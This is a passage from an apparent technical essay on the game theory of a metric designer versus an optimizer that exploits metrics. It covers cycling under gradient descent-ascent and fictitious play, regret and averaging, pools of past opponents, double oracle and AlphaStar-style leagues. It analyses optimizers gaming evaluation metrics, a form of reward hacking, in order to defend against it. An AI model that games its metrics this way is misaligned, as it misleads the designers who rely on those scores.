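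The test describes continuous adjustment. For simultaneous steps of size $\eta$, each round multiplies the distance in a given direction by the size of $1 - \eta\lambda$. This is below 1 only if

$$\eta < \frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

When the real part is zero, the limit on the step size is zero, so no revision is small enough for GDA to converge. When the real part is positive but small compared with the imaginary part, GDA can converge, but only with very small steps.

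The test also applies to the local minimax point discussed above, at the origin of $f = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$. The eigenvalues there are $\pm\sqrt{21}\,i$, so two players who adjust continuously will circle the point, and two who take simultaneous finite steps will spiral away from it.

Play can also settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. For $f = -\tfrac12x^2 + 4xy - y^2$, the eigenvalues at the origin are about $0.5 \pm 3.7i$, so small steps converge to it. But the designer could lower its loss by moving away if the optimizer stood still. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays in the middle because the saddle turns before the ball can roll off. So a settled contest doesn't prove that each side is doing the best it can against the other.

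### How curvature restores convergence

In the bilinear game, nothing but the opponent's strategy tells a player which way to move. A cost that rises with distance from some preferred strategy provides a second force. Suppose the designer pays $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2$ for departing from the equilibrium mix and the optimizer pays $\tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2$. If both costs enter the shared payoff, it becomes

$$f = \tfrac34 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2 + 4xy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2.$$

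The eigenvalues are now $\mu \pm 4i$. Play still rotates around the equilibrium, but its distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\mu t}$. If the players prefer some other mix, the equilibrium moves but the eigenvalues stay the same.

With finite simultaneous steps, one round multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-\eta\mu)^2 + 16\eta^2 = 1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2\left(\mu^2 + 16\right).$$

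The inward pull is proportional to $\eta$ and the outward drift to $\eta^2$, so smaller steps weaken the drift more than the pull, and the pull exceeds the drift once the steps are small enough. At $\eta = 0.025$, this requires the curvature $\mu$ to exceed a threshold slightly above 0.2. With $\mu = 1$, the distance falls by 2% per round and goes from 0.1 to 0.01 in 115 rounds, which is less than two turns.

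The order of updates matters most when curvature is weak. With $\mu = 0.1$ and the same step size, simultaneous play moves away from equilibrium by about 0.25% per round, while alternating play approaches it by about 0.25% per round on average. The continuous model predicts convergence in both cases. Rosca and colleagues show more generally that finite steps can make a stable equilibrium unstable, and that whether they do can depend on whether the players take turns.

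Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, extend the comparison to games with many variables. They assume that the payoff curves upward by at least a fixed amount in each of the minimizer's directions and downward by at least a fixed amount in each of the maximizer's. Both rules then converge from any starting point if the step sizes are suitable. The number of rounds simultaneous GDA needs can grow with the square of the ratio of the players' interaction to their curvature. Their proven bound for alternating GDA grows only in proportion to this ratio. In the example, neither rule converges without curvature. The ratio there is $4/\mu$, so halving a small $\mu$ makes simultaneous play take about four times as long, but alternating play only about twice as long.

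These penalties have to exist in the contest itself. A spammer may face one if disguising messages makes them less effective, but a benchmark developer who can switch exploits freely does not.

### Separating the pull from the rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, divide the Jacobian into two parts to show where rotation comes from:

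$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12\left(J + J^{\mathsf T}\right), \qquad A = \tfrac12\left(J - J^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

$S$ is symmetric and $A$ is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns changes its sign. If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a *potential game*. All players are in effect descending a single function, so ordinary results about gradient descent apply. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the game is *Hamiltonian*, named after the equations that describe frictionless motion in physics. Continuous play conserves half the squared length of the joint gradient, which in the two-metric example is $8(x^2 + y^2)$, so play again follows a circle. With curvature added, $S$ contains the two $\mu$ terms and $A$ contains the interaction of size 4.

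The split shows that conflict and rotation are different. Balduzzi and colleagues give a zero-sum game in which one player minimizes $x^2 + y^2$ and the other maximizes it. Neither player's best move depends on the other's, so nothing rotates. The minimizer settles at zero and the maximizer moves away from zero without limit. They also give a game that rotates even though the players' losses don't sum to zero.

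Metric contests that aren't zero-sum can therefore rotate too. Suppose that the optimizer's incentive to shift between exploits is only a quarter as strong as in the zero-sum game. The Jacobian becomes

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm 2i$. Play still circles, on an ellipse instead of a circle, and a turn takes twice as long. $S$ is no longer zero, but it pulls inward in some directions and pushes outward in others, and over a turn the two cancel. To find out whether a contest will settle, a designer therefore needs the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian, since a nonzero $S$ doesn't guarantee attraction.

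*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, restated the split a year later. The split applies to the Jacobian at a single point, and it divides the whole game only for special payoffs. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a game's gradients cannot in general be written as the sum of a potential game's gradients and a Hamiltonian game's gradients. When payoffs are quadratic, as in all the examples here, the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so one calculation covers the whole contest. With other payoffs, the balance between pull and rotation can change as the strategies move, and a contest that circles far from equilibrium may still settle once it comes close.

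## Computing the path when both sides learn from the whole record

In gradient descent-ascent, each side responds only to the opponent's latest strategy. A designer can instead use the whole record and choose the metric that would have done best against all past exploits together. If both sides learn this way in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. The metric in use usually keeps changing, however, and in games that are not zero-sum even the averages can cycle.

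### Fictitious play

In *fictitious play*, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each option and plays a best response to those frequencies. Brown introduced the rule in 1951, and Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies converge to the set of equilibria in zero-sum games (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*). Her theorem holds for every zero-sum game, every starting point and every way of breaking ties (Moon, 2026, *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*).

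In the two-metric example, the exploits earn 3 against A and 1 against B, so the optimizer games A if the designer has used A more than a third as often as B. The designer uses B if the optimizer has gamed A more than a third as often as B. Suppose both start with A, move at the same time, and keep their last choice if there is a tie.

| Rounds | Designer uses | Optimizer games | Gain per round |
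|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 3 |
| 2–5 | B | A | 0 |
| 6–21 | B | B | 1 |
| 22–27 | A | B | 0 |
| 28–30 | A | A | 3 |

The designer switches from A to B after the first round. The optimizer keeps gaming A until it has seen four rounds of B, then switches to gaming B. By then it has gamed A five times, so A has a loss of 15 in the designer's record, and the designer keeps B until the optimizer has gamed B 16 times. After 30 rounds, the designer has used A 10 times, the optimizer has gamed A 8 times, and the mean gain is 28/30, or about 0.93.

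The blocks get longer because each new round carries less weight as the record grows. The optimizer games B against B for 36 rounds starting at round 42, and for 160 rounds starting at round 830. Meanwhile, the frequencies drift towards 1/4 and the mean gain drifts towards 0.75.

| After round | Share of rounds using A | Share of rounds gaming A | Mean gain | Duality gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
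| 30 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.933 | 0.267 |
| 100 | 0.280 | 0.290 | 0.790 | 0.130 |
| 1,000 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.763 | 0.041 |

The last iterate makes no such progress, and its gap is still 3 or 1 in every round.

### From low regret to equilibrium

The averages converge for the reason given earlier, which is that both players' regrets grow more slowly than the record. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that over $T$ rounds the designer's average regret is at most $e_1$ and the optimizer's at most $e_2$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their average strategies. The payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so a designer who had played a fixed $p$ throughout would have lost $f(p,\bar q)$ per round. The two regret conditions are therefore

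$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t,q_t) - \min_{p} f(p,\bar q) \le e_1, \qquad \max_{q} f(\bar p,q) - \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t,q_t) \le e_2.$$

Adding them cancels the payoffs that the players actually received:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar p,\bar q) = \max_{q} f(\bar p,q) - \min_{p} f(p,\bar q) \le e_1 + e_2.$$

So neither player could gain more than $e_1+e_2$ by departing from the average pair. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits this link between regret and the average to Freund and Schapire (1999).

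After the 30 rounds above, the designer has lost 28 and would have lost 22 by using B throughout, so its regret is 6. The optimizer has gained 28 and would have gained 30 by gaming A throughout, so its regret is 2. Their average regrets, 6/30 and 2/30, add up to the gap of 0.267.

The proof uses only totals, so it would still hold if we shuffled the rounds. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites examples of learning rules whose averages have strong guarantees while play itself diverges, repeats periodically or is chaotic.

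The first inequality also bounds the designer's loss when the optimizer doesn't learn. Whatever mix of exploits the optimizer has used, the designer would have lost an average of at most 0.75 per round by always using one of the two metrics. A designer with average regret $e_1$ therefore loses an average of at most $0.75 + e_1$ per round.

Fictitious play doesn't give the designer this protection, because an opponent can predict it. An optimizer who knows the rule can work out the next metric and game it every time. The designer then settles into using A about once every four rounds and loses an average of 1.5 per round, twice the value of the game. Its average regret stays near 0.75 even though its frequencies match the equilibrium mix.

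### How long the average takes

From round 100 to round 1,000, the gap in the example fell by a factor of about 3.2, close to the square root of 10. This agrees with the classical bound that Abernethy and colleagues trace to Robinson's argument. If one player has $m$ options and the other has $n$, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, which is $t^{-1/2}$ for two metrics and two exploits. With ten of each, the bound shrinks as $t^{-1/18}$, so halving it takes about 260,000 times as many rounds.

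Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$. Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their slow paths depended on unfavourable tie-breaking. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) removed that dependence with a game of ten options per player, in which no ties occur after the first round and the rate is $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy and colleagues then built, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. With 20 options per player the rate is $t^{-1/4}$, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds.

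These games are elaborate constructions, and a metric contest may have a much simpler payoff table. If each exploit works against only one metric, as in the two-metric example, the table has positive entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For such tables, the $t^{-1/2}$ rate holds for any number of metrics if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The slow rates are partly due to larger steps in the record. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), fictitious play in continuous time converges at a rate of $1/T$.

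The averages can also keep moving after they have reached equilibrium. Suppose the designer adds a metric C on which either exploit earns 0.5. The designer's only equilibrium strategy is now to use C, but the optimizer is at equilibrium whenever it games A between one sixth and one half of the time. Moon proves that in games of this type, where a player has a range of equilibrium mixes that all use every option, that player's frequencies never settle on one mix if it starts with an empty record, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The mix of exploits can therefore keep shifting even when the designer has found the right metric.

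### Multiplicative weights and the regularized leader

Fictitious play reacts sharply to small differences. After round 30 of the example, A would have lost 24 against the exploits on record and B would have lost 22, so the designer drops A completely. *Multiplicative weights* is a gentler rule. Each player gives every option a weight, multiplies the weight after each round by a factor that depends on how well the option would have done, and chooses options with probability proportional to their weights. For the designer this means

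$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t\,e^{-3\eta q_t}}{p_t\,e^{-3\eta q_t} + (1-p_t)\,e^{-\eta(1-q_t)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A designer who started with equal weights and used $\eta = 0.1$ on the same 30 rounds would respond to the difference of 2 by choosing A with probability $1/(1+e^{0.2})$, or about 45%.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family called *follow-the-regularized-leader*. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, define it in continuous time. If $y(t)$ lists the total payoff each option would have earned so far, the player chooses the mixed strategy

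$$x(t) = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl\{\langle y(t),x\rangle - h(x)\bigr\}.$$

The first term is the total payoff of the mix $x$ over the record. The second, the regularizer, is a penalty that keeps the player from putting everything on the current leader. If $h$ is the negative entropy of the mix, this gives multiplicative weights. If $h$ is half the squared length of $x$, it gives a form of gradient play. In the two-metric example, that form follows the circles of the previous section as long as it stays away from the edges. With no penalty, the player puts everything on the current leader, which is fictitious play.

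The penalty limits a player's regret whatever the opponent does. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time the average regret is at most $\Omega/t$, where $\Omega$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $h$. For multiplicative weights with $n$ options and an even start, $\Omega = \ln n$, so adding metrics increases the bound only slowly. With two options the bound is about $0.69/t$ for each player, so by the theorem above the gap of the averages is at most $1.39/t$. When play proceeds in separate rounds, the worst-case bound shrinks more slowly, at order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and it holds only if the players reduce their step sizes over time.

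To use either rule, a player must know how every option would have done, including those it didn't choose. A designer with archived submissions can often rescore them under each metric. If each side sees only the result of the option it chose, the average can still converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but Hait and colleagues note that no rule can do better in general.

### Why regularized play keeps returning

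Despite these guarantees, the strategies themselves don't settle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that almost every path is recurrent. Their theorem requires the following:

- The game has two players and is zero-sum, or becomes so after rescaling each player's payoffs. A version also covers networks of such games among many players.
- The game has an interior equilibrium, in which both players use all their options.
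- Both players follow the regularized leader in continuous time. Their regularizers may differ, but each must be continuous and strictly convex, and smooth except where the player starts or stops using an option.

The proof uses Poincaré's theorem, like the earlier one for alternating gradient steps. Here the motion preserves volume in the space of differences between the options' accumulated payoffs, and a different conserved quantity keeps it bounded.

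For multiplicative weights in the two-metric example, the conserved quantity is

$$H = -\tfrac14\ln p - \tfrac34\ln(1-p) - \tfrac14\ln q - \tfrac34\ln(1-q).$$

Up to a constant, $H$ measures how far both strategies are from their equilibrium mixes. If both players start with an even split, the designer's use of A swings between about 4% and 61% forever. That share averages 25% over each cycle, and the mean gain is exactly 0.75.

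If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and then keep moving among the rest. This result requires regularizers with a minimum amount of curvature. Suppose the metric C above let either exploit earn 1 instead of 0.5. The designer would phase out C, since a mix of A and B loses only 0.75, and would then cycle between A and B. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find that play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither player mixes.

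### Separate rounds push play to the edge

Real contests take place in rounds, which makes the cycling worse. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) reports a result by Bailey and Piliouras for regularized learning in rounds, including multiplicative weights. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability.

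In the example we can check this directly. Let $u = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. When both players update at once, one round of multiplicative weights becomes

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta(4q_t-1), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta(4p_t-1).$$

In terms of $u$ and $w$, $H$ is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at equilibrium, and its slopes in the two directions are $p-\tfrac14$ and $q-\tfrac14$. Multiplying each slope by the change in that direction gives

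$$-\eta(4q-1)\left(p-\tfrac14\right) + \eta(4p-1)\left(q-\tfrac14\right) = 0.$$

The step is therefore tangent to the bowl's contour line. Since the bowl curves upwards everywhere, the step ends outside that line, as simultaneous gradient steps do. $H$ therefore rises in every round. This holds for any positive step size the players share, even one that shrinks over time, so play that starts away from equilibrium can never approach it. With a constant step size, $H$ grows without limit, which forces at least one player close to the edge at any time.

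Near equilibrium, the drift is slow. With $\eta = 0.1$, a full turn takes about 84 rounds and increases the distance from equilibrium by roughly a quarter. Later, the differences in the record become so large that the penalty hardly matters, and play resembles the long blocks of fictitious play. A designer who follows this rule may use one metric almost exclusively for a long time and then bring back another that seemed obsolete.

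### Shapley's cycle outside zero-sum games

If the game isn't zero-sum, the averages may also fail to converge. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Lloyd Shapley discovered this in 1964, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges to equilibrium.

We can restate the game as a contest over three metrics. The optimizer gains 1 if it games the metric in use. The designer gains 1 if the metric in use exposes the exploit. Each metric exposes only one exploit. Metric 2 exposes the exploit for metric 1, metric 3 exposes the exploit for metric 2, and metric 1 exposes the exploit for metric 3. Each cell gives the optimizer's gain, then the designer's.

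| | Designer uses 1 | Designer uses 2 | Designer uses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer games 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Optimizer games 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Optimizer games 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

At equilibrium both players choose each option a third of the time. If they start at metric 1 and its exploit, with the same tie rule as before, the designer uses metric 1 for one round, metric 2 for 6, metric 3 for 19, metric 1 for 48, metric 2 for 110 and metric 3 for 243. Each run is more than twice as long as the one before, so it contains more rounds than all the earlier runs combined. At the end of the last three runs, the metric just used accounts for 66%, 63% and 61% of all rounds so far, so the average keeps cycling along with the metric in use.

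The regret theorem doesn't prevent this, because its proof depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. Here both players sometimes get nothing, so the payoffs they received don't cancel when we add the two inequalities.

This kind of cycle requires at least three options on each side, apart from special cases with ties. Moon's list of games in which fictitious play converges includes zero-sum games, games where both players have two options, games where one has two and the other any number (provided no exact coincidences in the payoffs create extra ties), and games in which all players want the same outcome. A designer who chooses between two metrics therefore has less reason to fear a Shapley cycle, even if the optimizer's gain differs from the designer's loss.

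Learning can still cause substantial losses when the two sides' interests partly coincide. In the version of the two-metric example in which honest work earns the optimizer 0.8, if both sides use fictitious play starting from A and A, the optimizer works honestly in only 73 of the first 200 rounds, and the designer loses 0.475 per round. The designer's frequencies repeatedly enter and leave the range that makes honesty a best response. The hidden draw discussed earlier, with published odds inside that range, would avoid this loss if the optimizer believed the odds.

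### The impossibility theorem

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no alternative rule can converge in every game if it is deterministic, its next move depends continuously on the players' current mixed strategies, and it stays put at every equilibrium. The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence, under which some continuous measure of distance must fall whenever play is not at equilibrium and must be constant across each connected group of equilibria.

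The counterexample is a game with three options per player in which the equilibria form a closed loop. If all play converged to the loop in this sense, the rule would carry the entire space of strategies into a thin ring around it. This is impossible because the ring has a hole, the space of strategies doesn't, and a continuous motion of this kind can't create one. The theorem holds for both continuous and discrete time.

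Convergence is still possible in some cases. A game whose equilibria form a loop is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost any small change would remove. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges by moving straight toward an equilibrium chosen beforehand. But someone must first compute that equilibrium, which is believed to be intractable for large games in general. A rule that jumps to a random pair of strategies at each step will also eventually come close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long. Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't avoid the problem if the rule must stay put at all of them, because the impossibility then holds for a whole region of games instead of isolated cases.

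The theorem barely applies to zero-sum metric contests, because the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set and so can't form a loop. When interests are mixed, an older result by Hart and Mas-Colell, which Milionis and colleagues cite, is closer to a designer's situation. It shows that learning rules in which each player knows only its own payoffs can fail to converge even in games with a single equilibrium. A designer who doesn't know what honest work is worth to the optimizer has to use such a rule.

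### Whether to predict the equilibrium or the cycle

An equilibrium that play never reaches may be the wrong forecast. Papadimitriou and Piliouras argue that averages describe actual behaviour poorly, and that saying play converges on average is like saying that the moon converges to the earth instead of orbiting it. They propose predicting the *chain recurrent set* instead, which contains every state to which play could return given arbitrarily small errors along the way. When the players' interests agree closely enough, this set contains only the states where the learning rule stops. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, it contains every possible pair of strategies under the continuous form of multiplicative weights.

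In the two-metric example, this means that small disturbances could gradually move the contest from a narrow cycle to a wide one, or back. There is also some evidence that cycles help predict behaviour. Milionis and colleagues cite a study by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer in which cycles of best replies predicted the failure of six learning rules to converge, and experiments with human subjects supported the rules. The switching between A and B in the two-metric game is such a cycle. A related method, *α-Rank*, evaluates strategies by how much time an evolutionary process spends on them in the long run.

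One reply is that the cycling comes from the learning rule rather than the game. In their 2022 paper, Milionis and colleagues list several rules that provably converge in zero-sum games, such as optimistic mirror descent and the extragradient method. A designer who can choose the rule, and persuade or force the optimizer to respond gradually, needn't accept cycling. Milionis and colleagues also call the chain recurrent set, which two of them had proposed, brittle because small changes to the rule can alter it. They recommend a coarser description of where play can go.

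The proposal is also uninformative in the contests that cycle most, because a forecast that any pair of strategies may occur doesn't help a designer plan. The equilibrium is more useful for forecasting totals in a zero-sum contest, because low regret on both sides keeps the mean gaming gain close to 0.75 in the example, however wide the cycle. To forecast which metric and exploit will be in use next month, the designer needs to know the current strategies and the rule each side follows.

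## Using the average of past metrics

When both sides of a zero-sum contest learn with low regret, their average strategies approach equilibrium even though the metric in use keeps changing. The designer can play its average strategy by picking a past round at random before each new round, using the metric from that round, and hiding the choice until the optimizer has committed. Each metric then comes up in proportion to its past use.

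The regret theorem limits the loss from this draw, whatever the optimizer does. In the two-metric example, the definition of the duality gap gives

$$\max_q f(\bar p,q) = \min_p f(p,\bar q) + \mathrm{Gap}(\bar p,\bar q) \le 0.75 + \mathrm{Gap}(\bar p,\bar q),$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the average strategies. For the fictitious-play record computed earlier, the draw performs as follows.

| Length of record | Chance of drawing A | Highest expected loss per round |
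|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 100 rounds | 0.280 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.218 | 0.78 |

The latest metric, by contrast, loses 3 or 1 to an optimizer who can see it. After 30 rounds, the draw is only as good as keeping B permanently, but it improves as the record of past metrics grows.

Drawing from a record of hasty revisions gives no such protection. When the designer changed metrics in response to each exploit and the optimizer moved second, each metric was in use half the time. If the designer draws from that record, the optimizer can game A every time and gain 1.5 per round, more than it would gain if the designer kept B. The designer's regret was too high for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. A designer with a record like this has to calculate new weights for the old metrics.

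### Drawing a metric, averaging scores and averaging parameters

People use "averaging" for three different procedures. Suppose that metric $i$ has parameters $\theta_i$ and weight $w_i$, and gives submission $y$ the score $s(\theta_i,y)$.

| Procedure | Score of submission $y$ |
|---|---|
| Draw one metric at random | $s(\theta_i,y)$ for a single $i$, with probability $w_i$ |
| Average the scores | $\sum_i w_i\,s(\theta_i,y)$ |
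| Average the parameters | $s\left(\sum_i w_i\theta_i,\;y\right)$ |

The theorem is about random draws. All three procedures give the same expected reward if the score is linear in the parameters and the reward is proportional to the score. For example, if every metric is a weighted sum of accuracy, speed and length, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores.

In that case, averaging the scores is better in that the designer does not have to keep anything secret. If the designer in the two-metric example publishes a weighted average of one quarter A and three quarters B, gaming either metric earns 0.75, as under the hidden draw. The average also treats identical submissions alike, which a random draw does not.

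Drawing a metric at random and averaging the metrics are not equivalent when rewards depend on thresholds or rankings. Suppose a submission wins a prize if it scores at least 0.5, and an exploit scores 0.9 on one metric and 0.2 on another. If the designer draws one of the two metrics with equal probability, the exploit wins half the time. If the designer uses their average, the exploit scores 0.55 and always wins. With a pass mark of 0.6, it would still win half the time under the random draw but would never win under the average.

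The optimizer may also respond to the blend with exploits that don't appear in the record. The exploit C discussed earlier earns 0.9 under either metric. An optimizer who sees a single metric never uses C, since gaming that metric earns more. Once the designer blends the two scores, C becomes the best exploit. It would also be the best reply to the hidden draw, but it is easier to find when the blend is published because the optimizer can measure each trial submission's exact score. The designer should therefore search for exploits against the blend itself before relying on it.

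Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, so averaging the parameters of several networks can produce a useless metric. For example, two small networks can both compute $|x|$, one as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ and the other with the same two hidden units in the opposite order. Their input weights are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which average to $(0,0)$. The averaged network therefore gives every submission a score of 0, although the two original networks agree on every submission. GAN developers do average parameters, but over successive versions of one network, which are much more alike.

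Averaging the networks' scores, as developers do with ensembles of reward models, avoids this problem, but the result can differ from that of a random draw. In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues trained a generator of fake data against several classifiers at once by feeding it a weighted sum of their outputs. The payoff from this sum matches the expected payoff of drawing one classifier if the payoff is linear in the output, but the original GAN payoff uses a logarithm. If two equally weighted classifiers rate a fake at 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of their average is −0.69, while the average of their logarithms is −1.20.

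### Pools of past opponents

A designer can use a pool of past opponents instead of averaging metrics. Researchers first studied such pools in competitive coevolution, where two populations of programs evolve by competing against each other. In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed a "hall of fame" that keeps the best individual of every generation as an opponent for later generations.

Nolfi and Floreano, in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, tested the idea on simulated predator and prey robots. The predators had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, with ten runs in all. At first, each robot competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, and both sides cycled through the same strategies:

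- Chasing predators caught prey that stayed still near a wall.
- Fast-moving prey escaped the chasing predators.
- Predators that lay in wait caught the fast-moving prey.
- Prey that stayed still were safe from predators that lay in wait.

In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. The prey also found a hybrid strategy, circling until they detected a predator and then fleeing, which could in principle work against both kinds of predator. But it was probably less effective against each kind than the strategy specialized for that kind, so evolution replaced it with whichever specialized strategy suited the current predators. Averaged over the ten runs, performance against opponents from all generations didn't improve.

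Nolfi and Floreano then drew the ten opponents at random from all previous generations. Performance against opponents from every generation now rose steadily, and the robots refined their strategies instead of switching between them. Both versions used ten opponents, so the difference came from how far back the pool went. By the time the prey returned to fast movement in generation 58, the ten-generation pool no longer contained any prey from the period when prey first used fast movement.

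Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *Digital Red Queen*, where they used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in shared memory. They ran 96 contests and varied how many past champions each new program had to beat. Increasing the number from one to ten reduced three-way cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) by 77%. But programs that trained only against the previous champion also became better at beating or drawing with human-written programs they had never met, so progress didn't depend on the larger pool.

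A metric tested against a pool is still a single metric, though, so an optimizer who sees it can game it. The averaging theorem protects a designer only if they draw at random from the saved metrics. Testing against a pool helps more when one metric can resist many exploits at once, as the hybrid prey strategy did against predators.

### Double oracle and league training

The *double oracle* method, which Oliehoek and colleagues trace to McMahan and colleagues (2003), uses a pool to calculate how often to use each metric. Past frequencies don't matter. The method works as follows:

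1. Start with a few metrics and a few exploits.
2. Calculate the equilibrium of the game in which the players have only these options.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mix, searching all possible options.
4. Add these responses to the pool and return to step 2, or stop if neither player can improve.

In the two-metric example, this takes three rounds.

| Metrics in pool | Exploits in pool | Designer's mix | Value | What the search adds |
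|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | for A | A | 3 | Metric B |
| A, B | for A | B | 0 | Exploit for B |
| A, B | for A, for B | A with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | Nothing |

The double oracle method needs far fewer rounds here than fictitious play, but each round requires the designer to solve a game and search for new exploits. Its intermediate estimates can also be badly wrong. The value in the second round was 0 only because the pool didn't yet contain the exploit for B.

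With neural networks, an exact best response is usually too hard to find. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore used an approximate version of the method that stops when a limited search finds no improvement for either player. If each search comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best response, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by leaving the final mix. If the search is weak, the final mix may still be easy to exploit. Kumar and colleagues explain that *policy-space response oracles* use the same loop with trained agents, adding approximate best responses to a population and solving the game among its members.

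DeepMind developed a larger pool of opponents for AlphaStar, an AI system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that agents who train only against themselves can cycle indefinitely. Training against an equal mix of all past agents, as in fictitious play, avoids this. In AlphaStar's league, DeepMind also made opponents more likely to appear the more often they beat the current agent, and added "exploiters" to find weaknesses. DeepMind (2019) compares these exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

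The league trained three main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three exploiters attacked only the current main agents, and six looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. In online games, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. The equilibrium mix over all saved players gave little weight to old ones, which suggests that the league was improving instead of cycling. In a smaller experiment, agents trained only against themselves also earned high ratings, but they did worse against their own past versions.

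These results don't show how the agents would perform against people trying to exploit them. The human opponents played anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say this setup doesn't directly measure exploitation under repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals and found they became much better at spotting weaknesses. For a metric designer, the equivalent of an exploiter is a red team that attacks the current metric, since a pool of old exploits may not reveal its new weaknesses.

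### A comparison on wind turbines

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares training a controller against the latest adversary with training it against all earlier ones. The controller and adversary played a zero-sum game in a simulation of two turbines, one behind the other. The controller turned the turbines to reduce the effect of the front turbine's wake on the rear one. The adversary falsified the sensor readings within fixed limits, such as 10 degrees for wind direction and 4 metres per second for wind speed.

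The researchers tested three training methods:

- In the "Arms Race", each new controller trained only against the latest adversary.
- In "Synthetic Self Play", each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise, with an equal chance of meeting each.
- In "Self-Play", the controller and the adversary trained at the same time.

Each iteration of the first two methods lasted 250,000 simulation steps. The researchers then picked the best controller from each method and tested it against the strongest adversaries under five wind conditions.

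The best Arms Race controller was the most robust. Even in its worst case, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines that didn't steer their wakes, while a controller trained only on ordinary sensor noise lost 39% in its worst case. Synthetic Self Play did best in nearly all iterations when there was no adversary or only ordinary noise, although it lost some of its ability to handle accurate readings after iteration 8. The Arms Race controllers lost this ability much earlier, performing worst in iteration 4, but later regained it.

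This is weak evidence against the idea that training against a larger pool always gives a more robust result. The researchers warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. They also chose the best Arms Race controller, number 7, by testing controllers against adversaries from every iteration, so the winning method still used a pool, but for selection instead of training. Synthetic Self Play had to divide its training steps among more opponents, which left only about 30,000 steps for each by iteration 8.

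The study tested single controllers, so the averaging theorem doesn't predict which method should win. One could test the theorem by drawing a saved controller at random for each episode and comparing the average result with that of the latest controller.

### The costs of a pool

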